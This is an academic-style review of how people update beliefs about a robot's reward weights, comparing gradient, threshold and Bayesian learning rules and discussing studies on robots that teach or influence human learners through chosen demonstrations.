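People may not react to a small surprise. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, simulate a threshold learner, who makes the gradient update only when the gradient's size exceeds a threshold ε. In the delivery robot example with ε = 0.4, an observer whose estimate lies between 2.4 and 3.6 would never change it, however often the robot repeated its two choices. Someone who began at 3.5 would stay half a point too high. Dallas and colleagues describe a similar effect in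 people who teach robots. A robot may be updating all the time, but the teacher might recognise that it has learned something only once its behaviour visibly changes.

Ignoring large surprises can also make sense. Troussard and colleagues tested a "self-paced" learner that skips demonstrations that are too improbable under its current weights, and gradually relaxes the limit. In three grid environments, it finished with roughly half the error of a learner that used every demonstration at every step.

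Tian and colleagues' formulas for their gradient and threshold learners use the slope of P, while the derivation above uses the slope of log P. For a single observation, the two slopes have the same direction but different sizes. In the delivery robot example, which has two options, the slope of log P has size 1 − P, so the step grows with the surprise. The slope of P has size P(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.5 and almost zero for behaviour that the observer thought nearly impossible. A learner that followed the printed threshold rule literally would therefore ignore very large surprises as well as small ones. This may just be loose notation, since Tian and colleagues describe the learner as doing maximum likelihood estimation.

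### Why the choice of rule matters to a robot

Robots already plan with gradient models of people. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) simulates a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal, where each has an incentive to leave the work to the other. The simulated person keeps a single estimate of one of the robot's reward weights, the penalty on effort. After each push, the person compares the robot's force with the force predicted from this estimate, then adjusts the estimate by a gradient step.

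A robot that plans around this learning can do well if the person learns as assumed. Losey and Sadigh also paired a robot that assumed people learn with simulated people who never updated their beliefs. In some of these cases, the robot did worse than one that acted as if the person already knew its weights, because it put effort into signals that taught the person nothing. The robot did less badly when it assumed a faster learner, because it then sent fewer signals.

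If a wrong update rule can do this much harm, one option is to estimate the rule from people's behaviour. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) did this for people estimating the state of the world. After each attempt at a task, the system asked what the person had been trying to do. It then searched for a way of processing observations that would have made the person's actions nearly optimal. In a lunar lander game, it learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, possibly because players tend to underestimate tilt. The 12 users did substantially better with the altered observations.

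### Fitting the rule to behaviour

Tian and colleagues extend the approach from the state of the world to what they call a person's internal model, which can describe a robot's physics, the person's goal or the person's preferences. They write the internal model as a list of numbers, θ_H, and treat learning as a dynamical system in which θ_H is the state and each observation updates it. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, had already treated robots' own learning rules this way, for example to calculate how long a self-driving car might need to recognise whether an oncoming driver will turn. They had chosen those rules themselves, but a person's learning rule is unknown, so Tian and colleagues estimate it in three steps.

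They begin with a likelihood objective. Nobody can record a person's internal model, but it should show in what the person does. Tian and colleagues assume that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, given their internal model at that moment:

P(u_t | x_t; θ_t) ∝ exp(V(x_t, u_t; θ_t)).

Here x_t is the state of the world at time t, u_t is the person's action, and θ_t is their internal model. V is the total reward the person would expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The computer searches for a starting model θ_0 and an update rule f that together make the recorded actions as probable as possible. That is, it maximises

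Σ log P(u_t | x_t; θ_t), where θ_{t+1} = f(θ_0, states and actions so far),

with the sum running over every moment of every recording. Imagine a new player who fires the lander's engine too hard at first and gradually stops doing so. An update rule scores well if it has the player start out underestimating the engine and correct this at about the rate at which the overreaction fades.

Scoring even one candidate rule this way would usually take far too long. The internal model changes at every step, so the computer would have to solve a new planning problem for each moment of each recording. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a linear-quadratic approximation. They assume that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action,

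x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,

and that the person loses reward in proportion to squared distance from the goal and squared effort. Control engineers have long known the solution to this problem. The best action is u* = −K x, where the matrix K comes from a standard formula, the Riccati equation. The Boltzmann rule then gives a bell curve centred on u*, and the fit depends mainly on the squared gap between what the person did and what would have been best under the internal model attributed to them. The Riccati solution also has known derivatives, so the computer can work out how to change the update rule to improve the score.

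The approximation assumes that the person responds only to the current state and plans as if the robot will contribute nothing. It also assumes that the person acts on their current estimate without trying things out to learn.

The update rule is a transformer, a neural network that can draw on every item in a sequence when it makes a prediction. At each time step, it receives the state, the person's action and the resulting state, and it outputs the next internal model. For the lander, the internal model is two numbers. In principle, the network could reproduce a gradient rule, a threshold rule or a rule nobody has written down. It can also use the whole history, whereas the gradient rule uses only the latest estimate. But the designer has to retrain it for each task.

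### Planning with the fitted rule

A robot can plan what the person will learn once it has an update rule. Tian and colleagues define a planning problem whose state combines the physical state with the person's internal model. A robot action changes the physical state and therefore what the person observes, which changes the internal model. The robot and the person share control, and in all the experiments the arm or lander carries out the average of their commands.

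To make the robot teach, Tian and colleagues give it the reward

−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²,

where θ* is the correct model, u is the command carried out, and u_H is the person's command. The robot therefore loses reward while the person's model is wrong, and also whenever it overrides the person. It finds a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulation that includes the fitted update rule. Nobody tells it how to teach.

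### Tests on simulated learners

In simulation, Tian and colleagues could compare the fitted rule with the true one. They collected 50 demonstrations in each environment, with random robot actions so the data would cover many ways the internal model could change.

Two environments concerned physics. In one, a simulated person had to learn how strongly a lander's engine acts. In the other, the person steered a robot arm that lagged in one direction because of a slightly defective motor. The people were either gradient learners or threshold learners. As training made their actions more probable under the fitted rule, the rule also predicted their internal models more accurately. People learned almost as well from robots that planned with the fitted rule as from robots that knew the true rule, and much faster than they did alone or with random interference. The robot usually stopped intervening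 once the person's model was good enough. The exception was the threshold learner with the robot arm, whose remaining error produced gradients too small to learn from, so the robot kept intervening.

The other two environments concerned what the person wanted, and the learners were gradient-based or Bayesian. In one, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but had not noticed that only one had room. In the other, the person preferred to move the gripper straight to a cup, but the robot knew that a grasp from above would be more reliable. This time, the robot's reward included only task performance and a penalty for interference, not the person's internal model. A robot that modelled people's preferences as changeable still pushed hard at the start, then needed to help less and finished with a lower task cost. A robot that assumed fixed preferences pushed too weakly to change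 them and eventually gave in to the person's commands.

These tests show that the method can recover quite different update rules, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated people had quadratic rewards, as the approximation requires. The preference simulations also make the peculiar assumption that people take the jointly produced movement as evidence about what they themselves want. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead describe such a person as having a fixed reward and changing subgoals. The robot is always right in these simulations, so they don't show what happens when it steers someone towards a worse goal.

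### Teaching people to steer a robot arm

In their study with real people, Tian and colleagues used a seven-joint robot arm. Participants pointed a finger at a webcam to steer the gripper around four goals in a diamond pattern. Software gave the arm a bias in one of two directions, which participants had to learn to counteract. The team fitted a single average update rule to data from twelve people who practised without help, then tested it with another ten. Each of the ten used one biased arm that taught and another that did not, in random order, with three attempts of about a minute on each.

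The teaching robot exaggerated the bias at the start, which pushed the gripper well off the path and made the problem obvious. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best commands under the arm's true physics, measured by squared distance, when they worked with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = .001). But survey answers showed no significant effect on how much participants thought they had improved (p = .689) or how well they thought they understood the arm (p = .299). Tian and colleagues suspect that the sessions were too short.

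The result makes it plausible that the teaching helped, but it is weak evidence that the fitted rule describes how people learn. If people learned faster with the teaching robot, its advantage should have grown between the first and second halves of the session. The test for this change was only marginal (p = .098). Tian and colleagues report no later test with the robot's help switched off, so some of the improvement could be a reaction to the robot's pushes rather than learning. They also compared teaching only with no teaching, so a robot that planned with a plain gradient rule, or that exaggerated the bias for the first few seconds, might have done as well.

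Another limitation is that the twelve people in the fitting group learned without help, whereas the robot used the fitted rule to predict how people would respond to its interventions. Random robot actions had addressed this mismatch in the simulations, but the real data had nothing equivalent.

More fundamentally, nobody in these experiments was estimating a robot's reward weights. The study with real people concerned the robot's physics, and the preference simulations concerned the person's own reward. Tian and colleagues also had to infer real people's internal models from their actions, assuming that people act almost optimally given what they believe. They warn that if this assumption fails, for example because someone is short-sighted, the network will compensate by fitting a false internal model, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways.

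Applying the method to reward weights would require both new numbers in θ_H and actions that depend on what the person believes. A passenger who just watches a car provides no such actions. The people in Losey and Sadigh's simulations do, because how hard they push depends on how much work they expect the robot to do. But Tian and colleagues' simplified person plans as if the robot will do nothing, so a belief about the robot's weights would never affect this person's actions.

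### How flexible the rule should be

Research on how people learn from their own rewards gives some reason to prefer a flexible model. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best hand-written model, which adjusts a stored value for each option after every payoff, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. Using a neural network to learn the form of the adjustment raised this only to 60.8%. Adding a richer memory of past payoffs and choices raised it to 68.3%. If the same is true of people watching robots, the main problem with the gradient observer may be that it stores only its current weights, and changing the step formula would help little.

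Flexible models need a lot of data. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks with only a few units to the choices of animals and people in similar tasks. The networks predicted choices better than hand-written Bayesian and reinforcement learning models, but in the animal data this took 500 to 3,000 trials per subject. In one task with mice, first training a larger network on all the subjects together reduced the number from 3,000 to 350. A robot meeting a new user will have much less data, which is probably why Tian and colleagues suggest starting from a model trained on many people and adapting it to each one.

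With so little data, it may be better to choose among a few simple rules. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) have the robot keep a probability for each of several ways the person might learn, and update these probabilities as the person responds. They tested this only in simulation, and in the simplest version the person tells the robot their entire belief after every robot action. The method also assumes that a person's way of learning stays constant, although they describe how to relax this assumption.

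People may well change how they respond once a robot starts to influence them. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one, over more than 25 interactions. Existing methods influenced participants in the first few interactions, but participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. Sagheb and colleagues' method remained more effective because the robot kept learning how its actions were changing the person's responses.

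## Which update rule fits people better

A Bayesian observer and a gradient observer can use the same features and the same likelihood, but the Bayesian observer carries a full set of probabilities from one observation to the next, while the gradient observer carries a single estimate. With enough evidence, both may settle near the same answer. The differences appear earlier, so a study that tests people only after the last example, as Huang and colleagues' driving study did, can hardly tell the two apart.

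### Where the predictions differ

The update rules differ most clearly in how the order of the evidence affects them. A Bayesian observer multiplies likelihoods, so the final probabilities don't depend on the order. Suppose the delivery robot walks through the patch first and then makes its 2-step detour. The Bayesian's average estimate of w falls to 2.30 after the first observation, whereas in the original order it rose to 3.70. After the second observation, the average returns to 3, with the same probabilities as in the original order.

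The gradient observer, again with β = 1 and η = 1, ends up somewhere else.

| | Estimate before | Expected mud patches | Observed mud patches | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 2 (through the mud) | 3 | 0.731 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Observation 1 (detour of 2 steps) | 2.73 | 0.325 | 0 | 3.06 |

In the original order the estimate ended at 2.94. The later observation has slightly more influence, because the first step makes the second observation more surprising. The gap of about 0.1 between the two orders would be impossible to detect in people's answers, and with a step size of 0.1 it would shrink to about 0.001. But the gap grows when similar observations come in a block. After five detours followed by five walks through mud, the gradient observer's estimate is 2.39, and in the reverse order it is 3.61. The Bayesian observer is 95% sure that w = 3 in either order.

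A Bayesian observer also takes smaller steps as it becomes more certain. The first detour moves its average estimate by 0.70. If the robot has already made each of its two choices three times, one more detour moves that estimate by only 0.17. The gradient observer's estimate still moves by about 0.3 each time, no matter how many choices it has already seen.

Contradictory evidence produces a less obvious contrast. Suppose an observer is almost certain that the mud penalty is high, with probability 0.98 for w = 5 and 0.01 for each of the other values. The robot then walks three times through a patch of mud it could have avoided by taking 2 extra steps.

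| Estimate of w | At the start | After one walk | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian observer (average) | 4.94 | 4.39 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| Gradient observer | 4.94 | 3.99 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

The Bayesian observer changes its estimate little at first and then sharply, while the gradient observer takes its largest step immediately. This pattern depends on the Bayesian knowing how reliably the robot chooses. *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (Devaine and Daunizeau, 2017) models a Bayesian who has to estimate both how much another person minds a cost such as delay or effort and how noisy that person's choices are. In simulations with 40 observed choices, the estimated attitude followed the true one when the true one was close to the observer's initial guess, but levelled off when it was further away, because the observer attributed the more surprising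 choices to noise. A weak reaction to very surprising behaviour is therefore not evidence against Bayesian updating in general.

The two observers also differ when there are two possible explanations. Suppose a person knows that the robot has either w = 1 or w = 5 and thinks both equally likely. A gradient observer can only represent this as a single value, such as w = 3. For a patch that would take 3 extra steps to avoid, both observers give the robot a 50% chance of walking through. After it walks through, the Bayesian observer gives it a 79% chance of doing the same next time, and the gradient observer gives it 62%.

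People's confidence could also help show which rule fits them better, because a gradient observer has no measure of certainty. It could base its confidence on how small recent surprises have been, but those surprises don't shrink as the delivery robot repeats its pair of choices. If people become surer while their estimate stays the same, the plain gradient rule leaves out part of what they are doing.

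### When the two nearly coincide

Much of the contrast depends on the constant step size. If a belief is roughly bell-shaped, Bayes' rule moves its average by about

variance of the belief × slope of the log-likelihood.

A gradient observer whose step size equals the variance moves almost like a Bayesian. The uniform prior over 1, 3 and 5 has a variance of 2.67, and the slope for the first detour is 0.269, which gives a step of 0.72. The Bayesian's average moves by 0.70. The variance then falls to 2.01, and the second step takes the gradient observer to 2.85, compared with exactly 3 for the Bayesian. This observer has to track the variance as well as the estimate, which lets it take shrinking steps and report confidence, but it still can't represent two separate explanations with nothing in between.

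For some beliefs the match is exact. Suppose someone is estimating how often an AI system answers correctly. The person starts with the estimate b₀, held as firmly as if it came from n₀ earlier trials. Let f be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a common choice of prior (a beta distribution), the Bayesian average after t trials is

b_t = (n₀b₀ + number of correct answers) / (n₀ + t),

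which one can rearrange as

b_t = b_{t−1} + (f_t − b_{t−1}) / (n₀ + t).

This is a prediction-error rule, in which the estimate moves by a fraction of the gap between what happened and what the person expected. The usual prediction-error rule keeps that fraction constant, but here, with n₀ = 10, it falls from 1/11 on the first trial to 1/20 on the tenth. In this setting, then, asking whether people are Bayesian or gradient learners means asking whether the fraction shrinks at the Bayesian rate.

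### Reported beliefs about an AI's accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared many such rules in *The Belief Update Gate*, using data from one of their earlier experiments. The 240 participants worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future. The experiment produced 7,200 ratings, in 720 series of ten.

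The researchers could classify 656 of the series. For each one, they used a score that penalises extra parameters to pick the best of 13 models. Each model predicts all ten reports from the opening belief and the AI's record.

| Model | How the reported belief changes | Series it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Never | 233 |
| Good and bad news | By a constant fraction of the gap, with one fraction for good surprises and another for bad | 171 |
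| Discounted Bayes (two versions) | By Bayes' rule, with older trials counting less | 39 |
| Threshold Bayes | To the Bayesian value, but only once that is far enough from the last report | 33 |
| Prediction error | By a constant fraction of the gap | 28 |
| Weighted Bayes | By Bayes' rule, with all evidence scaled up or down | 18 |
| Standard Bayes | By Bayes' rule | 6 |

The other five models split the remaining 128 series, and none of them was the best fit for more than 32. In one of the five, people give less weight to evidence against what they already believe.

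Standard Bayes did badly partly because it had no adjustable number. Its prior strength came from participants' own answers, given before each task, about what they would believe after one correct or incorrect outcome. Where those answers were unusable, the researchers mostly set it to 10. Weighted Bayes is a fairer comparison, since scaling all the evidence amounts to letting the prior strength vary. When shrinking and constant steps each have one adjustable number, shrinking steps fit best in 18 series and constant steps in 28. This is weak evidence for constant steps, because when Biswas and colleagues simulated ten-trial series from weighted Bayes and ran the same comparison, it picked weighted Bayes only 8% of the time. It identified the right model more often for series simulated from no update (60%), threshold Bayes (48%) and good and bad news (40%).

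The firmer result counts against both rules. Participants left their report exactly unchanged on 67.3% of trials, whereas standard Bayes would leave about 5% unchanged, and a constant-step rule also implies some change after nearly every outcome. The slope relating people's changes to the Bayesian ones was 0.49 across all trials, which looks as if people consistently updated less than Bayes predicts, but it was 0.95 among the reports that changed. Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the second figure as near-Bayesian learning, because it excludes every trial on which people didn't change their report.

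People's beliefs may change without their reports changing, since they may round or not bother to move a slider by two points. Threshold Bayes allows for this, because small changes in belief add up until they are large enough to change the report. The threshold learner that Tian and colleagues simulated permanently discards small surprises, so a long run of mild evidence would distinguish the two models. Reports changed slightly more often in the first three trials (36% to 37%) than later (roughly 29% to 33%). This would happen if update steps shrink over time, but also if people get tired of the slider.

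The study measured beliefs about how often an AI is right, a single frequency about which people got explicit feedback. Someone estimating reward weights gets no such feedback and has to work out what the robot would have done under other weights. The reluctance to revise a report and the unequal response to good and bad news could plausibly carry over, but the study can't show how people infer a trade-off between features from a robot's behaviour.

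### Estimating what another agent values

No published experiment appears to compare gradient and Bayesian updating in people estimating a robot's reward weights. The closest is in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023), where participants played a game in which they steered a small robot around a grid while a computer-controlled predator moved about. The predator maximised a reward with a positive weight on one of three features (trees, red ground or the participant's robot) and zero on the other two. In the relevant experiment, 150 people predicted the predator's moves and, after each game, rated how much it liked or disliked each feature.

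Nearly all participants (99.3%) gave ratings closer to the truth than someone who had learned nothing would have. The researchers then compared several algorithms with the ratings. One was Bayesian and scored candidate weights by how well they predicted each of the predator's moves. Another, from the maximum-entropy family, used the gradient rule, which adjusts the weights by observed minus expected features. The Bayesian model fitted best, with an adjusted R² of 0.09 against −0.34 for the next best model. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average rating every time.

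This result supports Bayesian updating less than it seems to. The maximum-entropy algorithm can't handle features that move, so it was bound to fail for the third of participants whose predator chased their robot. Wise and colleagues suspect it also performed worse because most grid cells contained no feature. The algorithm went over the same observations up to 1,000 times, unlike a person who takes one gradient step and moves on. If both algorithms had used the same likelihood, repeated gradient steps would have ended near the peak of the Bayesian belief. The comparison is therefore more a test of the two likelihoods than of how people update. The winning model also left about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

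Participants became more confident in their predictions during the game, which fits a Bayesian account. But their predictions also became more accurate, so someone with a single estimate could have grown more confident by noticing that improvement.

Studies of people judging other people come closer to testing the rule itself. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), 46 observers watched 16 other people divide points between themselves and a stranger. The observers estimated each person's preferred split before seeing any decisions and again after 4, 8 and 12. Depending on the condition, they saw the choices, the time each choice took, both or neither. A slow choice suggests that the two options were about equally attractive, so timing alone carries information about the person's preferred split.

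Bavard and colleagues compared a Bayesian model with a delta rule, which moves a single estimate by a constant fraction of the gap between that estimate and a simple reading of the latest decision. Observers learned close to the Bayesian optimum when they could see choices, but fell well short of it when they saw only timing. In the timing-only case, the delta rule's predictions correlated with observers' final estimates at 0.47, compared with 0.10 for the Bayesian model. The difference between these correlations is significant only in a one-sided test (p = .029). The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers fitted the delta rule's starting estimate and step size to participants but intended the Bayesian model as an optimal benchmark. The pattern still makes sense, since the Bayesian model has to update beliefs about five quantities at once to learn from timing, and people may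 well use a simpler method when the full calculation gets that hard.

Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to reward weights in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*. Participants accepted or rejected splits of money on behalf of a "Teacher" and learned each time what the Teacher would have preferred. After each piece of feedback, the best of seven models updated its estimates of how much the Teacher minded getting less than the other player and how much the Teacher minded getting more. It fit people's choices better than models that learn a separate response to each split, so people apparently inferred something like weights and revised them with feedback. None of the seven models was explicitly Bayesian, so the study doesn't show whether people also tracked their uncertainty.

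### Different people may use different rules

These comparisons all test which rule fits best overall, but in Biswas and colleagues' data no single model fit best for much more than a third of the series. Losey and O'Malley don't have to choose one rule, because their robot infers how each person teaches or learns.

When the person is the teacher, the robot keeps a probability for each combination of what the person wants and how the person teaches. In the first example, a robot sorts screws into short and long, and a person points to one short screw per round. Some people point to the short screw nearest the cut-off, and others to any short screw. A robot that mistakes the second kind of teacher for the first will put the cut-off too low. Across 100,000 simulated users, the robot that inferred both the cut-off and the teaching style made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one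 style or a fixed mixture. This was true even when 90% of users pointed to the screw nearest the cut-off and the robot started by giving the two styles equal probability.

In a second simulation, the robot learned reward weights from demonstrations on an 8-by-8 grid with 4, 8 or 16 features. The simulated demonstrators leaned to varying degrees towards squares with a high or a low immediate reward. A robot that inferred this bias along with the weights lost significantly less reward than one that assumed either extreme, at every number of features and every noise level. Inferring the bias also helped when some of the demonstrators' actions were completely random, which the robot's model did not include. However, Losey and O'Malley did not compare this robot with one that assumes no bias, which is the usual assumption in IRL.

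In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, the robot is the teacher. A robot arm moves towards either a cup or a plate, and a simulated person has to work out which. Every simulated person applies Bayes' rule, but with one of two likelihoods. Some learn most from exaggerated movements that swing away from the other object, and some from direct ones. After each movement the person reports their belief, and the robot checks which kind of learner would have arrived at it. The robot starts with slightly exaggerated movements, which teach both kinds reasonably well, and then adapts to the individual. After about five movements it teaches as well as a robot that knew each person's type from the start, even if its initial guess about the mix of types was wrong. Losey and O'Malley also describe a version that deliberately picks movements that the two types would respond to differently.

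Both kinds of learner in this simulation are Bayesian, but the same method could include a gradient learner. After the delivery robot's first detour, the Bayesian observer's average is 3.70 and the gradient observer's estimate is 3.27. If a person says 3.3, and people's answers scatter around their true estimate with a standard deviation of 0.3, a robot that began with even odds on the two rules would now put 71% on the gradient rule. But the robot has to know the step size, because a gradient observer with η = 2.6 would also have said 3.70.

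### Whether the two accounts really compete

Both rules may fit people, because Bayes' rule could describe the problem a mind solves while a gradient step describes the procedure it uses, a distinction cognitive scientists already make. Tian and colleagues take this view when they note that an exact posterior and a gradient-based point estimate are both compatible with probabilistic models of cognition. Similarly, Wise and colleagues use random sampling to compute their Bayesian model's results without proposing that people do the same.

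The reply can be right, because a person who sized each step by the variance would be following a gradient and approximating Bayes' rule at the same time. But if any departure from Bayes' rule can pass as an approximation, no evidence could count against the reply. The reply therefore has to specify which approximation people use and what errors it should produce. For example, taking constant steps with no record of uncertainty produces specific errors, such as the block-order effect.

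A constant step is also sometimes good Bayesian practice, because someone who thinks a robot's reward weights may change should count recent behaviour more heavily. The discounted models of Biswas and colleagues work like this. If each trial counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, a thousand trials together count for no more than five undiscounted ones. A passenger whose car gets regular software updates could reasonably think this way, so an order effect is evidence against Bayesian updating only if people believe the weights are fixed.

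### An experiment that could tell them apart

A good test would therefore first tell participants that the robot's weights never change and how often the robot makes mistakes. Participants could watch a robot like the delivery robot, state their best estimate of w after each choice, and bet on what the robot will do next. Bets would discourage the unchanged reports that Biswas and colleagues found, because people would lose money by failing to update an outdated belief.

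The unknown step size matters less if the experiment estimates it from each person's first update. Someone who goes from 3 to 3.70 after the first detour could be the Bayesian or a gradient observer with η = 2.6. Once η is set to that value, the constant-step rule has no free parameters left, and it predicts that the second observation will take the person to 2.59. The Bayesian would return to 3.

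Each participant would see either all the detours first or all the walks through mud first. A difference in final estimates between the two orders would favour a constant step. In a later part, the experimenter could tell participants that the robot is one of two models, w = 1 or w = 5, and check for the jump to 79% after a single choice. This part matters most for the levels-of-analysis reply, because a gradient observer with a variance-sized step can imitate a Bayesian in the first part but has trouble with two separate explanations. Half the participants should give an estimate only at the end, in case asking after every choice makes people update step by step.

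The analysis would have to use the same likelihood for every model, which the predator study did not do, and fit each person separately. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should simulate participants of each type and check that the analysis can tell which type each one is. The results of Biswas and colleagues suggest that it would often fail to do so with ten reports per person and a dozen similar models.

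## Teaching people a robot's weights through chosen examples

A robot can choose which examples to show people instead of leaving them to learn from whatever it happens to do. Huang and colleagues chose driving examples this way, but their algorithm fixed the whole sequence before anyone saw it. Later researchers have tested people during teaching to find out what each example adds to what a particular person already believes.

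### How a demonstration narrows the weights

Each comparison between the robot's path and an alternative leaves a half-space of possible weights, those on one side of a flat boundary. The delivery robot's two choices together leave values of w from 2 to 4. The weights consistent with every such comparison form the behaviour equivalence class, the set under which the behaviour is optimal. A perfect learner learns more from a demonstration when this set is smaller.

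Brown and Niekum (2018) show in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that where a demonstration starts can greatly affect how much it reveals about a robot's weights. Their robot crosses a small grid of white cells and one grey cell to reach a corner. One route shows that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white, without showing whether grey is worse, because the route would also be optimal if both were equally bad. A route that starts in the top right cell and avoids the grey cell narrows the possible weights as much as seeing the robot's behaviour from every cell would.

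Brown and Niekum find a small teaching set by listing the constraints that the robot's behaviour in all situations places on its reward weights, then repeatedly picking the demonstration that supplies the most missing constraints. This is a standard approximate solution to the set cover problem. The method suits a learner who draws every valid conclusion from every example.

People may find such examples hard because they are close to the boundary between two behaviours. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tried showing easier examples first. This ordering had no strong effect, although people did better on difficult tests when the examples were visually simple and each resembled the one before. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), covers the whole line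 of work. It reports that the more information a demonstration contained by its measure, the less informative participants rated it. Lee came to suspect that the measure was flawed, because it would give an example the same score if the robot showed it twice in a row.

### Why an example can teach one person and not another

Standard IRL generates alternatives by changing one action on the robot's path and continuing optimally from there. Some of these alternatives make little sense to a person. For example, no set of weights would make a robot carefully avoid one patch of mud and then needlessly walk through another. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers take the alternative from the person's beliefs instead. Someone who believes the weights are θ′ expects ξ(θ′), the best path under θ′. This is the counterfactual,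 and the person learns that

θ·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ(θ′))) ≥ 0.

If the robot does exactly what the person expected, the two paths are the same and the left-hand side is zero for every θ, so the person learns nothing.

| What the person believes | What they learn from the 2-step detour | What they learn from the walk through mud |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | w is at least 2 | Nothing, they expected it |
| w = 3 | Nothing, they expected it | Nothing, they expected it |
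| w = 5 | Nothing, they expected it | w is at most 4 |

A perfect learner would learn both limits on the mud penalty, whatever they believed beforehand. The modelled person learns a limit only when an example surprises them, so the robot should show the detour to someone who underestimates the penalty and the walk through mud to someone who overestimates it.

The robot doesn't know what the person believes, so it samples several possible beliefs and works out what each would lead the person to expect. It then shows the example whose constraints would most shrink the region of remaining weights, updates its model of the person, and repeats until no example would shrink the region further.

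### A fixed sequence that may have moved too fast

The researchers tested this selection method on 216 people and analysed data from 212 of them. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid games, then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts per game. Half saw examples chosen based on what they were likely to expect, and half saw examples chosen by the earlier method. A perfect learner would have learned equally much from either set.

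The new method raised the share of correct answers on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = .048) but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = .002). It made no significant difference overall, and participants said it took more mental effort. The easy tests covered what the early demonstrations taught, and the hard tests covered what the later ones taught, so the researchers concluded that the sequence had perhaps moved on from the early concepts too quickly.

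This is plausible, but both groups saw a fixed sequence, so the study can't show that adapting the sequence would have helped. Lee also suggests that participants may have imitated the later demonstrations because they remembered those better. When Lee later analysed the three games separately, the differences were significant in only one.

The study did produce a useful way to predict how hard a test would be, based on the share of the person's likely beliefs that would lead to the right answer. People answered 86% of the tests correctly when this share was large, 71% when it was medium and 40% when it was small.

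### Tracking beliefs with a particle filter

To adapt the examples during a lesson, the robot needs a running estimate of what the person believes. Half-spaces alone can't provide one, because people don't always learn from what they have seen. Suppose someone has watched the 2-step detour, so under the model, they now believe that w is at least 2. If they then predict that the robot will walk through the next patch of the same kind, their prediction implies that w is at most 2. The two half-spaces overlap only where w is exactly 2.

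Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore use a particle filter. Each particle is one belief the person might hold, meaning a full set of reward weights, and it carries a probability. Only the ratios between reward weights matter, so the filter scales each set to length 1, which places the particles on the surface of a sphere. Each new constraint multiplies a particle's probability by

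1 if c·θ ≥ 0, or exp(κ c·θ) if c·θ < 0,

and the filter then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here θ is the particle's set of reward weights, and c is an arrow of length 1 that points from the boundary straight into the consistent side. All beliefs on that side get the same factor, since each of them would explain the demonstration. On the other side, the factor falls exponentially with distance from the boundary, following the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for spheres.

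The number κ sets how much a person learns from each constraint. At κ = 0 they learn nothing, and at large values they rule out almost every belief that conflicts with the constraint. Lee and colleagues used κ = 2 for everyone because they had found that it worked well in practice. The smallest possible factor is then exp(−2), or about 0.14, so no single constraint eliminates a belief.

For the delivery robot, with three equally likely beliefs at the start, the formula gives the following.

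| | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor from observation 1 (detour of 2 steps) | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor from observation 2 (through the mud) | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Belief after both | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

After the same two observations, the noisy Bayesian observer in the earlier example gave w = 5 a probability of only 0.245. The filter hardly penalizes w = 5 because its factor depends on the angle between the weight vector and the boundary, and weight vectors with penalties of 4 and 5 point in almost the same direction. The Boltzmann rule instead depends on how much reward the robot would have lost. Measuring mud in different units would change the angles but not the lost reward. Lee and colleagues do not report testing whether people's beliefs change as the filter predicts.

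After several updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability, which leaves the filter with little detail among the likely beliefs. To detect this, the filter computes the effective number of particles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. This number is 1,000 for a thousand equally likely particles and about 1 when a single particle dominates. When it falls below a threshold, the filter draws a new set of particles in which likely beliefs appear more often, and adds a little random noise to spread out the copies. Huang and colleagues only changed the probabilities of a fixed set of candidates, so their model could not add detail this way.

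Sometimes a person's answer contradicts nearly everything the filter has inferred. The factors are then small for almost every particle, and reweighting would only shift probability among particles that are all wrong. If the total probability before rescaling drops below a threshold, the filter resets by adding new particles that mostly agree with the latest answer. Lee took the idea from robot navigation, where a robot's estimate of its position becomes useless if someone picks the robot up and moves it.

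### Lessons, tests and corrections

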